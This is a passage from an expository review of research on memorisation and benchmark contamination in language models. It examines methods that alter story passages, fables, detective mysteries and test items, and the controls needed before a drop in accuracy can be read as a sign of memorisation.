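The models in this experiment are now old, but the reasoning still applies. However, MemoReason's results suggest that although invented facts may remove the conflict with memory, they also remove any help that memory gives. A score on a fictitious passage could therefore underestimate how well a model reads about subjects it knows. The difference was slight in Basmov and colleagues' single sentences, but 6.5 to 8.1 points on the variant reasoning questions in MemoReason, where the passages were usually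 more than a thousand characters long.

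## What happens when the passage comes from a well-known story?

Most of the passages so far were encyclopedia text or short statements of fact, where a tester can replace a name or date and leave the rest almost unchanged. Stories are harder to alter, and researchers who use them have mostly renamed the characters and kept the plot. *∞Bench* (2024), a test that uses very long texts, does this to whole novels. Renaming lowers scores a lot on some tasks, but models still recognise many of the renamed passages. Very few tests change an event in a famous story and check whether the model's conclusion changes with it.

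### Why stories are harder to alter

The events of a plot depend on one another, so making the dog bark in the "Silver Blaze" example meant changing or cutting text in five places.

Srivastava and colleagues masked the names in stories and found that a story can also be identifiable without them. Even a short extract can be recognisable. With the names left in, models gave the right book and author for an average of 63.8% of the English passages, which averaged about 65 tokens.

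Questions about motives and morals cause another problem, because the text may contain no word that states the answer. In the fable "The Wolf and the Crane", a wolf promises a reward to whoever removes a bone from his throat. A crane removes it, and the wolf then says that getting its head back unharmed is reward enough. The moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked. A tester can't change this moral by replacing a name. The tester would have to change what the wolf does, perhaps by having him reward the crane, and people might then disagree about the new moral.

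### Recognising a story after the names change

In *Memorization Over Reasoning?*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) borrow the distinction between verbatim and gist memory from psychology. They argue that a model should understand fictional characters through gist memory and reasoning, and that a test is misleading if the model can pass it by recalling exact lines. They therefore looked for edits that would block verbatim memory but preserve the characters' relationships and the main events.

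They took 200 passages, with an average length of 312 words, from 11 television series, 9 films and 20 novels. They then asked GPT-4o which work each passage came from:

| Version of the passage | Source named correctly | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 98% |
| Names masked (P0, P1 and so on) | 82% | 86% |
| Names replaced | 74% | 80% |
| Other telltale details replaced | 96% | 96% |
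| Names and details replaced | 72% | 80% |

The 96% and 72% figures measure how often GPT-4o recognised a work, not how well it understood one, although the abstract describes the fall between them as a reduction in "memorization-driven performance". The model still recognised nearly three-quarters of the passages after both changes, so it could have used its memory of those works to answer questions about them.

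When the names were replaced, GPT-4o recognised short passages much less often than long ones. It named the source 26% of the time with 25 words, 48% with 50 words, 52% with 100 words and 74% with the full passage. With the original names, it did so 96% of the time at every length. Jiang and Ferraro see these results as evidence of verbatim memory, but the rise from 26% to 74% suggests that GPT-4o also used clues that build up over a passage, such as the plot and the way people talk. When it explained its guesses, it mentioned character names 84% of the time, the content of the dialogue 66%, and the setting and the style of humour 46% each. These explanations may not reflect how it reached its answers, but they fit the effect of length. Testers can therefore disguise a story better by using a short extract as well as new names.

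Naming the source doesn't require verbatim memory either. A person who couldn't quote a line of *The Big Bang Theory* could still recognise a scene from it. Newer models have this kind of gist memory. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 and two other models the titles of well-known stories and asked for stories in Urdu. The models often retold the existing plots.

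### Six tasks with new names

*Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026), a reworked version of the 2024 paper, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. It replaced the main characters' names with Chinese ones (Sheldon became Jie Zhang), which disguised the source better than the earlier paper's replacements. GPT-4o's success rate at naming the source fell from 98% to 40%, Llama's from 94% to 24%, and DeepSeek's from 96% to 32%.

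They then used the same kind of replacement in six existing tests of how well models understand characters. Each cell gives the score with the original names and then with the new ones:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say who speaks each line of a TV scene | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Find the mentions of the culprit in *CSI* scripts | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
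| Summarise a TV episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Group the words that refer to the same film character | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Answer questions about dialogue from *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
| Choose a personality trait for a character in a classic novel | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

The summary scores measure overlap with a reference summary, and the *CSI* and film scores are F1. The others are percentages correct.

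The largest loss was GPT-4o's 46.2 points on the speaker task (the abstract gives 45.2). In the 2024 paper, it lost only 14.6 points on this task, falling from 44.8% to 30.2%. Its scores with replaced names were almost the same in both papers, so the loss was larger in 2026 because it did much better with the original names, perhaps because the prompts differed. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how the test is set up.

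Jiang and Ferraro attribute the losses to verbatim memory, but new names can also stop a model from using gist memory, which Jiang and Ferraro consider legitimate. Someone who knows *The Big Bang Theory* can recognise Sheldon's lines because they sound like Sheldon. If the correct answer is now "Jie Zhang", the reader can't use that knowledge without first working out that Jie Zhang is Sheldon. Jiang and Ferraro added short descriptions of the characters to make up for this, but the descriptions made little difference. That is some evidence against the gist-memory explanation, although a few general adjectives are a poor substitute for knowing a series.

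They also checked that people could still answer the questions after the names changed. Three people answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the original names and then with new ones. Their scores changed by at most 2.7 points, and they judged none of the questions unsolvable. However, everyone answered the same questions twice in the same order, so they could have remembered their first answers. It would have been better to give each version to different people. The person who knew the series scored 86.6% with the original names, while the other two scored 46.2% and 60.7%, so familiarity seems to help people a great deal too.

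Losses on the *Friends* questions were small, between 2.8 and 5.7 points, probably because the answers were phrases in the dialogue, which a model can copy without knowing who the characters are.

### Asking the model to use gist memory

Jiang and Ferraro also tried to change how models used their memory without editing the text. Their "gist" prompt told the model to identify speakers from relationships, key events and personality traits, and not to recall who said the lines. A "verbatim" prompt told it to recall the names directly, without any reasoning. The table gives the percentage of speakers identified correctly with the original names, averaged over two wordings of each prompt:

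| Model | Ordinary prompt | Verbatim prompt | Gist prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 77.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.2 | 57.4 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The abstract says the gist prompt "maintains performance", but it lowered all three scores by about 7 or 8 points. That is much less than the loss from changing the names.

Jiang and Ferraro conclude that models rely on verbatim memory by default, since the verbatim prompt made little difference. That may be right, but a model may not be able to control how it reaches an answer, even when a prompt tells it to. The gist prompt may have led the models to reason from the scene, with worse results, or they may have recalled the speaker as usual and then avoided the obvious answer. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

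With the new names, adding the gist prompt lowered 15 of the 18 scores across the six tasks and three models, and raised only two, by 2 points at most. These results don't support the paper's further claim that performance "partially recovers" with the gist prompt.

### The morals of fables

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out the moral of a story. It uses 709 fables and other short tales, mostly from the Western tradition and averaging 133 words. The model must choose the original moral from five options. Two of the wrong options come from other fables, one of them with some of the characters' traits added. A language model wrote the other two, one from the characters' traits alone and the other from the opening of the story alone. People checked the options and replaced unsuitable ones.

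Because models have probably seen many of these fables, Marcuzzo and colleagues also made three kinds of change:

- **Characters.** They swapped characters for similar ones. In the fable of the mountain that gives birth to a mouse, the mountain became a volcano and the mouse a rat.
- **Adjectives.** They added traits taken from the characters of another fable, and made that fable's moral one of the wrong options.
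- **Tautologies.** They added an empty sentence such as "It is what it is" at the start or end, along with a wrong option to match, such as "Accept things as they are".

The scores are percentages correct:

| Change | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 73.6 |
| Characters swapped | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Adjectives added | 81.0 | 72.5 |
| Tautology at the start | 79.8 | 73.6 |
| Tautology at the end | 80.0 | 68.9 |
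| Tautologies at both ends | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| All of the above | 71.7 | 63.1 |

Swapping the characters lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.8 points, or about 13 of the 709 fables. GPT-4o could still have been remembering the morals instead of working them out. A volcano that groans in labour and produces a rat is still easy to recognise, because hardly any other story has that plot. The swap is also an answer-preserving edit, so a remembered moral would still be correct. Marcuzzo and colleagues designed it to detect models that simply associate certain animals with certain morals. It can detect these, but not a model that remembers the whole fable.

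The combined changes lowered GPT-4o's score by 12.3 points, but most of that drop probably has little to do with memory. GPT-4o chose one of the newly added wrong morals in 11.2% of its answers, nearly as much as the drop. Some of those answers might have been wrong anyway, since the new options could take the place of old wrong ones. Still, the added sentences seem to have misled the model much as Jia and Liang's sentence about Jeff Dean did. If anything, the losses seem more likely to point away from memorisation, because a model that remembered the original moral would have had a good reason to ignore a tautology. Marcuzzo and colleagues, however, suggest that the losses may be a sign of memorisation.

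Another version of the test replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o chose this option only 30.1% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 17.3%. A model that firmly remembered the moral could have noticed that it was missing, but the low scores may just reflect a tendency to avoid answering "none". About a fifth of the morals that GPT-4o wrongly picked were ones it had called false when asked about them separately. For Claude, the share was 38%.

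Marcuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that most current models have probably seen both the stories and their morals in training. They think newly written fables would be a better test, though more expensive to produce. But like other invented passages, new fables would be a poor test of recall.

### Renaming the culprit

The culprit's name in a detective story is a short answer that is easy to score. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) asked three OpenAI models to name the culprit in out-of-copyright mysteries, including "Silver Blaze". Some versions replaced all the characters' names, sometimes with names from *Harry Potter*, Hollywood or Bollywood. Across all versions, GPT-4-turbo was right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and GPT-4o-mini 74.1%.

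*Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that the new names caused GPT-4o a loss of only about 1 to 3%. It is unclear which names did the most harm. Gupta's abstract attributes it to widely recognised ones, but in the reported results the models did better with famous names than when all the names in a story were swapped.

Unlike the changes to the fables, the new names change the correct answer. The horse's trainer in "Silver Blaze" is still guilty, but answering "John Straker" would now be a sign that the model remembers the original story. Gupta reports accuracy without counting how often the models gave the original name, so the results don't show how many mistakes came from memory.

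The correct answers are also hard to interpret. The models read the whole story, including the part where the detective reveals the culprit, so they could copy the new name from the ending without following the clues. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) makes the related criticism that naming the culprit doesn't show what evidence a model used.

### Changing what happens

To find out whether a model follows an altered plot, a tester has to change an event and then ask about a consequence of that event. No published study seems to have done this with passages from famous stories and reported how often the inferred answer changes, but two lines of research come close.

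*Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) introduced 29,849 altered versions of very short stories that aren't famous. In one, Pierre loves Halloween, and in the altered sentence he has decided to be a werewolf this year. The task is to rewrite the original ending to fit the change, with as few edits as possible.

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) describes a story about Kimmy's trip to Paris that was altered so that her plane crashes and kills everyone on board. A version of OLMo trained on example answers still repeated the original ending, in which the travellers go shopping and see the sights and Kimmy is "very excited". The model may have remembered this ending, but it could also have copied it from the prompt, which includes the original. This single example also doesn't show how often such failures happen.

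In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) changed facts in classic fairy tales, myths and legends, but to create plot holes rather than to detect memorisation. They had a language model find a fact in the first part of a story and rewrite the whole story with that fact reversed. They then joined the original first part to the rewritten remainder, which contradicted it. People checked about 300 of these stories and accepted 207 as having a real plot hole. Adding an equal number of unaltered stories brought the total to 414.

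The models had to say whether each story contained a plot hole, and guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76%, the same as a group of English students who judged 50 of the stories. GPT-4o scored 64% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 57%. On 200 longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words, the best model scored only 61%. These models are old, and newer ones may do much better.

These scores measure whether a model notices a contradiction, and memory could help with that. A model that knows the original story might spot a change by comparing the passage with it, or might recognise an unaltered story and assume it has no plot hole. A low score is therefore a sign of poor reading or poor use of memory, but it doesn't show that the model gave a remembered answer.

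The method could be adapted to test memory, since one of its steps produces a complete story with the fact reversed throughout. A tester could ask a question whose answer depends on that fact and compare the answers for the original and rewritten stories. However, Ahuja and colleagues left out the facts that mattered most to the plot, because reversing them would have made the story nonsensical. They also discarded stories that needed more than five changes. These rules would probably exclude the kind of fact that a famous conclusion depends on, such as the dog's silence in "Silver Blaze". Testers would probably have to edit such passages by hand, which would limit a test to a small number of stories.

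## Can altered passages repair a contaminated benchmark?

Altering passages to detect memorisation might also make a contaminated test usable again. If the altered passage supports a different answer, a model that repeats the old answer gets no credit for it. Repair is attractive because good tests are expensive to replace. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, note that GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions written by experts, cost more than $120,000 to produce.

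LastingBench repairs existing tests by rewriting their passages. RepLiQA replaces them with new documents about invented people and events.

### How LastingBench rewrites a test

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, automated the repair of tests with long passages. The method has four steps:

1. Look for leakage. A model answers the question without the passage, then a reworded question with the passage, and then a question that contradicts the original one. The item counts as leaked if the model is right without the passage, is wrong on the reworded question, or still gives the original answer to the contradictory one.
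2. Find the evidence. A reasoning model answers the reworded question and quotes the sentences it used. A search program uses this response to find the most similar parts of the passage. If the model can't answer from those parts alone, the search is repeated.
3. Rewrite the evidence. A model makes up a plausible wrong answer and changes the evidence just enough to support it. It produces several versions.
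4. Choose the version that most contradicts what the model knows, and put it back into the passage.

The question stays the same, so it should still require the same reasoning.

The last step uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For each rewritten version of the evidence, Fang and colleagues take the perplexity of the question alone and subtract its perplexity when it follows that evidence. They keep the version with the highest result. But the first number is the same for every version, so the rule as written picks the evidence that makes the question easiest to predict. The answer doesn't appear in the formula, so it is hard to see how this measures a contradiction with the model's knowledge.

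None of the steps requires a person to check the new passage. That is risky, given how many of the model-written questions and answers in MemoReason needed correction.

### Leakage and scores

Fang and colleagues applied the method to four tests from LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. Questions in 2WikiMQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue require facts from several documents, while each question in MultiFieldQA-en uses one. Without the passage, the nine models correctly answered 26 to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, 23 to 35% in 2WikiMQA, and 7 to 27% in MuSiQue.

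The other two leakage tests are harder to interpret. On HotpotQA, models gave the original answer to 13% to 40% of the contradictory questions. However, the passage still contained that answer, so a model that misread the question could have copied it. Rewording the questions lowered Qwen3-8B's score on 2WikiMQA from 83% to 50% but raised Phi-4's from 63% to 80%. Memory of the original wording can't explain a rise, so something else must also affect these scores.

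To repair the benchmarks, Fang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to check each item for leakage, then rewrote 61% of the items in MuSiQue, 71% in HotpotQA, 77% in MultiFieldQA-en and 81% in 2WikiMQA. These shares may overstate memorisation, because one positive result out of three is enough to flag an item. The algorithm as printed also flags an item when the model gets the reworded question wrong, even if it would have got the original wrong too. The paper's text, however, rules this out.

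The table shows the scores of six of the 11 models before and after the rewriting, in percent:

| Model | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiFieldQA-en |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 → 55 | 69 → 45 | 51 → 39 | 46 → 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 → 53 | 72 → 42 | 57 → 41 | 36 → 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83 → 53 | 64 → 41 | 35 → 35 | 42 → 31 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 → 53 | 60 → 33 | 36 → 29 | 34 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49 → 45 | 60 → 41 | 23 → 33 | 41 → 36 |
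| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53 → 59 | 54 → 48 | 29 → 32 | 27 → 28 |

All 11 models lost between 6 and 30 points on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, five models lost points, five gained and one stayed the same.

Fang and colleagues call these exact-match scores, but many are higher than the same model's F1 score. That should be impossible, because an exact match also gets full F1 credit. On the original 2WikiMQA, for example, Phi-4 has an exact-match score of 63% and an F1 score of 23. The scoring probably accepted any response that contained the correct answer, including one that also mentioned the original answer. The choice of measure changes the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the highest exact-match score of the 11 models on the rewritten HotpotQA, but its F1 score is 26, compared with 47 for GPT-4o.

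### Does a lower score mean that the repair worked?

Fang and colleagues see the lower scores as a more trustworthy measure of how well the models reason. Scores should fall if memory had inflated them, but they would also fall if the rewriting had damaged the passages. LastingBench changes only the evidence that its search finds, and the passages run to thousands of words, so another sentence may still support the original answer.

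The new answers may also be hard to believe. The prompt specifies a plausible answer, but the paper's example replaces "Dubai" with "Mars". Models are more likely to keep a remembered answer when the passage is implausible, as earlier sections described. Fang and colleagues don't report how often the models gave the original answers, so the results don't show how much of the drop in performance came from models answering from memory.

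Fang and colleagues compared LastingBench with a simpler method, in which a model picks a random new answer and rewrites the evidence to match. Averaged over ten models, the HotpotQA score was 60% on the original passages, 45% after the random rewriting and 41% after LastingBench's. They conclude that LastingBench is better at preventing cheating. However, the remembered answer is wrong in both rewritten versions, so memory should be equally useless in both. LastingBench's lower score may mean only that its passages are harder or more confusing.

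To judge a repair, one needs to know how a model would have scored if it had never seen the test. Sun, Wang and colleagues created this situation for 20 ways of updating a test. They took ten models that showed no sign of contamination, trained copies of them on the original test, and compared the results question by question. They used two measures:

- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the update.
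- *Contamination resistance* is the share of updated questions on which a model gets the same result before and after it trains on the original test.

Leaving a test unchanged gives perfect fidelity but may give poor resistance, while replacing it with an unrelated test gives good resistance but poor fidelity. None of the 20 methods did well on both measures, and none had significantly better resistance than an unchanged test on all five benchmarks.

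Two results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show the trade-off. With the milder of two kinds of contamination, the unchanged test had a resistance of 0.882. Replacing words with synonyms raised resistance only to 0.888, with a fidelity of 0.935. Having a language model write new questions that required more analysis raised resistance to 0.970, but fidelity was only 0.666. This means a clean model's result changed on a third of the questions, which suggests that the new test measured something different.

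LastingBench was not among these methods, which change the questions or answer options, but the same approach would suit it. A tester could apply LastingBench's rewriting to documents that no model has seen. If scores fell on those documents too, the rewriting would be making the test harder.

### Writing new documents instead

Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of old answers in *RepLiQA* by having new documents written from scratch. They hired a company whose writers in India invented 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each, on 17 topics such as local news, folklore and cybersecurity. One document reports a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. Each document took between 1 and 1.5 hours to write and annotate, not counting research, or at least about 18,000 hours in total.

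Each document has five questions. The question writers saw only an automatic summary of the document, so that some questions would have no answer in the full text. About a fifth are unanswerable, and the correct response to these is to say so. Other workers answered the questions using only the full document.

To delay contamination, Monteiro and colleagues divided the documents into five parts and planned to release them between June 2024 and June 2025. They tested 18 models of the time on the first part and, for comparison, tested most of them on TriviaQA, whose documents describe real things. They measured recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's response.

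The models generally did worse on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA, and the recall of Cohere's Command R+ fell by half. Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 8B and Snowflake's Arctic did about equally well on both tests. When Monteiro and colleagues tested some of the models without the documents, scores on RepLiQA were poor, while those on TriviaQA hardly fell. The GPT models did slightly better on TriviaQA without the documents.

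This is good evidence that the models couldn't answer RepLiQA's questions from memory, but much weaker evidence for the researchers' broader conclusion that models tend to rely more on memory than on the documents they are given. As Tighidet and colleagues point out, the gap between the two tests could come from a difference in difficulty. The answers also differ in form. Most of TriviaQA's answers are names or short phrases, while RepLiQA's annotators could add details after the main point. A model that left out those details would lose recall even if it had understood the document.

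RepLiQA can measure how well a model reads unfamiliar documents. Unlike a rewritten test, it has no original for comparison, so it cannot measure how much worse the model reads them than familiar ones.

### Why repaired tests age

Altered passages can enter training data just as the originals did. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about a transformed test of reward models, which score other models' answers. The transformed problems were new when the test came out, but they stay the same and may become contaminated over time.

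A model that has trained on the altered passage may remember the edited answer, so giving that answer no longer shows that it read the passage. Its memorisation ratio would then fall even if it read no better than before.

Models can memorise a benchmark's answers even when its facts are invented. Sun, Wang and colleagues trained ten models on 1,000 RepLiQA items and then asked the questions without the documents. In the heavier of the two training conditions, accuracy rose by 92.9 percentage points for Yi-1.5-34B but by only 1.9 for Falcon3-10B.

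Contamination can also be hard to notice when the wording has changed. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses such a case. The model's developers meant to train it on paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 tests, but accidentally included paraphrases of GPQA's test questions. They didn't notice the problem while routinely monitoring the model's scores during training, because the slow improvement looked like real progress. Outsiders found the paraphrased questions in the published training data.

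Fang and colleagues argue that models are less likely to memorise their rewritten passages. They trained four models on the original and rewritten versions of 2WikiMQA, and the training loss, which measures prediction error, was always higher on the rewritten version. The rewritten text was therefore harder to predict, as expected if the models had already learned the originals, but the models may still have memorised it during training. A more direct test would be to give the trained models the questions without the passages and count how often they produce the edited answers.

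RepLiQA's staged release protects each part only until it is published, because models trained after that may have seen it. The April 2025 part came out on schedule, and *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), a study of question-answering systems, used it to make sure that its language model hadn't seen the documents. The researchers corrected ten mislabelled items in that part. They also trained a smaller model on another part of RepLiQA, although Monteiro and colleagues had asked people not to use it for training. They write that all five parts had been released over a year but call the April part the most recent, so it is unclear whether the last one appeared in June 2025 as planned.

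Another option is to keep the altered passages private. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) does this with a set of altered numerical problems, so that developers can't prepare for them. But outsiders then can't check the items for mistakes. The items are also hard to keep private when the model runs on a company's servers, because the tester has to send them there. For this reason, Monteiro and colleagues treated the first part of RepLiQA as potentially leaked before they published it.

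### Making new variants from templates

MemoReason's templates offer a compromise, since they can produce new fictitious passages while keeping the real original for comparison. Tighidet and colleagues say this helps reduce the effects of leakage. If a model has memorised the invented launch date from last year's version, that date will be wrong in this year's.

Some evidence suggests that memorising one version of an item doesn't help a model with another. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation, used pairs of nearly identical items from WinoGrande, a test in which a small change of wording reverses the correct answer. The researchers put only one item from each pair into the training data, and the models did not generalise from it to the other item. However, WinoGrande's items are very short, so the result may not hold for long passages in which most of the text stays the same.

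Some answers also stay the same when a passage's names and numbers change. In MemoReason, these are the answers to the invariant and refusal questions, which make up eight of the 12 questions about each passage. A model trained on one version could remember these answers and reuse them on all later versions.

Even for the other four questions, a developer could generate thousands of variants and train a model on them. The model would still have to find the new values in the passage, but it could learn in advance which two dates to subtract. Its score would be weak evidence of how well it reads a passage built on a template it hasn't seen. Preventing that requires new templates, which take far more work than new variants.

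## What else could cause a drop in accuracy, or hide one?

A model can lose accuracy on an altered passage without having memorised the original. It can also answer every question about the altered passage correctly even if it has memorised the whole original. A tester therefore needs controls for false alarms and some idea of which kinds of memorisation the test would miss.

### False alarms

Several things besides memorisation can lower a score or lead a model to give the original answer:

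| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The edit made the passage incoherent or ambiguous | People answer the question from the altered passage |
| The altered passage is coherent but harder to read | An answer-preserving edit to the same sentence |
| The new detail is implausible | A second version with a more plausible detail |
| The model takes the change for a typing error and corrects it | A prompt that says unusual details are deliberate |
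| Invented names are hard to keep track of | The same renaming in a passage the model has never seen |
| The prompt doesn't say whether to follow the passage or the facts | The same question asked both ways |
| The wording of the question gives away the original answer | Similar questions about unseen passages, asked without the passages |

Ordinary editing can lower scores even when the answer stays the same. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced passages in nine reading tests with versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only versions that still contained the expected answers. They ran 13 language models on seven of the tests, and the average loss ranged from 3.9% of the original score on BoolQ to 22.2% on DROP, which has many questions that need counting or arithmetic. A model that remembered the original answer would still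 have been right, so recall of that answer can't explain the losses.

Some of the items were probably faulty. An edit can make an answer wrong even if the answer still appears in the passage. People checked only 210 altered passages, all from SQuAD 2.0, on which at least one older system had gone from right to wrong. They could still find the correct answer in 86% of these passages, so about one in seven of these failures may have come from a bad edit.

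The type of edit made little difference to whether those older systems failed, but its location seemed to matter. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where every system stayed right, but in only 34.5% of cases where a system went wrong. An edit that changes the answer usually alters that sentence or one the answer depends on. If the tester's control is a paraphrase elsewhere in the passage, it will probably lower accuracy too little, and the drop after a changed fact will look more like memorisation than it should.

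### When the model corrects the edit

A model may detect a change but reinterpret it to fit the original. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and went back to the Fibonacci sequence, which solves the famous version. Another prompt specified that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, but the model treated this as a typing error.

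To separate this behaviour from careless reading, Jang and colleagues had a language model judge from the first 15 paragraphs of each solution whether the solver had interpreted the changed condition correctly. They then calculated accuracy for only the solutions that had. On 34 altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B interpreted the condition correctly 82% of the time, and 49% of those solutions were correct. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, interpreted it correctly 76% of the time, and 59% of those solutions were correct. The reported margins of error overlap, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but both models often went wrong after interpreting the change correctly.

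Correcting a supposed mistake depends partly on memory, because a model can't restore the original without having learned it. But the model hasn't failed to read the passage, and it might follow the altered text if told in the prompt that the change was deliberate. Such a warning doesn't always work, as the Tower of Hanoi example shows.

The study also shows that sound edits are hard to make. A language model proposed 1,100 altered mathematics problems, but only 84 remained after checks that each was free of contradictions, had a solution, and had a different answer from the original.

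A familiar format can also cause a drop in accuracy. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) pairs genuine riddles with altered ones that need only ordinary reasoning. Eight of the nine models tested still looked for an inventive answer to more than a third of the altered riddles. The riddle format alone might prompt this, whether or not the model has seen the riddle before.

Memorisation seems to have contributed too. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 means no connection) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). The format alone doesn't easily explain this, since all the altered items looked like riddles. A tester could run the same check on passages by measuring how well the model has memorised each one and seeing whether accuracy drops more on those it has memorised better.

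### Strange names and unclear instructions

Changing only the names or only the numbers in MemoReason gave different results for different models, so it didn't settle whether invented names are harder to follow. Tighidet and colleagues leave the cause of the accuracy gap open. Renaming people in a passage the model has never seen would help identify the cause, because the model can't be relying on memory of that passage. If accuracy falls as much there as it does on familiar passages, the names themselves are probably the problem.

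An unclear instruction can make a sensible answer look like a failure. If the prompt just says "answer the question", a model that knows the passage is false may reasonably give the true answer. Small changes in phrasing can also matter, as the results with "of course" showed. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) studies this by putting the same claim into 19 kinds of expression. A tester can reduce the problem by stating the altered detail in the same form as the original, and by asking both what the passage says and what is actually true. A model that answers both questions correctly has followed the passage and can still recall the facts.

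### Pairing a changed fact with a paraphrase

Using both answer-changing and answer-preserving edits is more informative than using either alone. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* applied both to school mathematics problems in 11 languages, testing three reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers selected problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts without writing any working.

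They then made two versions of each problem. One had a single number raised slightly, which should change the answer. The other was a paraphrase with the same numbers. Some of the results:

| Model and language | Original answer after the number changed (no working) | Same, with working | Correct after a paraphrase (no working) | Same, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, English | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
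| 32B, English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| 7B, Swahili | 52% | 19% | 45% | 35% |
| 32B, Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

The researchers conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly worked them out afresh. The rate of original answers probably overstates memorisation. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer before and after the change about 10% of the time, which suggests that some edits didn't affect the answer. The 32B model's rate in English was 20% when it showed its working, so up to half of those "original" answers may have been correct for the altered problems. The researchers also seem to have counted a problem if any of ten attempts produced the original answer, which makes coincidental matches more likely.

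Chance could also lower the paraphrase scores. A model that solved a problem once in ten attempts might fail all ten the next time, even with the same wording. Rerunning the unchanged problems would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

The 7B model's results in Swahili show why the second edit is useful. The model failed most of the paraphrases, and did even worse on them when it wrote out its working, so it probably had trouble with Swahili in general. It also repeated the original answer more than half the time when it wrote no working, which on its own would look like strong evidence of memorisation.

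A good score on paraphrases makes dependence on the exact wording unlikely, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. A model that remembers the gist of a problem could recognise a reworded version and recall the answer.

### Memorisation that the test misses

A model can give the edited answer and still remember the original. In Zhong and colleagues' test of well-known facts, Qwen3-4B usually gave the edited answer, although it had answered every question correctly without a passage. An altered-passage test records only the final answer, so it can't show whether a model that follows the passage has also memorised the original.

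The tester may also have changed a detail the model doesn't remember, even if it knows the story. A model that remembered the silent dog in "Silver Blaze" but not the curry would appear to be reading carefully if the tester changed only the curry.

An edit can also stop the model from recalling something it knows. Recall may depend on fairly exact cues, which the altered version may not provide. The *Hubble* models, for example, didn't carry over what they had learned from one test item to its near-identical partner. A heavily rewritten passage is therefore more likely to hide memorisation than one with a single changed detail.

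Finally, a model may answer from memory both before and after the edit. If it remembers the moral of a fable, it will still answer a question about the moral correctly when a volcano replaces the mountain. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of contamination in MMLU, makes a related distinction between verbatim memory, which paraphrasing a question deals with, and more diffuse memory, which requires new material to detect.

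General knowledge can hide a failure to read in the same way. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested five models on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test that supplies evidence with each question. Without the evidence, the models kept between 64% and 89% of their performance above chance. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the questions, and think the models probably knew enough biology to answer them. If an edit left the answers to such questions unchanged, a high score would be weak proof that a model had read the evidence.

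### Does memory make a model fragile or robust?

Some researchers damage the input instead of giving it a new meaning, and they disagree about what memorisation should do to the results.

Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Interpolation?*, expect a model's performance on memorised text to fall sharply when the text is slightly corrupted. Their method, PEARL, has a model continue a passage, then repeats the task after flipping some of the bits that encode the text, which corrupts a few characters. It increases the damage in steps and measures the largest fall in performance from one step to the next. If that fall exceeds a threshold, PEARL classifies the passage as memorised.

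To test PEARL, Djiré and colleagues took 1,000 texts from the training data of Pythia-410M and trained the model on them again to try to make it memorise them. After ten rounds, PEARL flagged more than 20% of these texts, compared with about 2% of 1,000 texts from a collection that the model hadn't seen. It still missed most of the texts used in the retraining.

They then tried GPT-4o on 100 samples from each of three sources:

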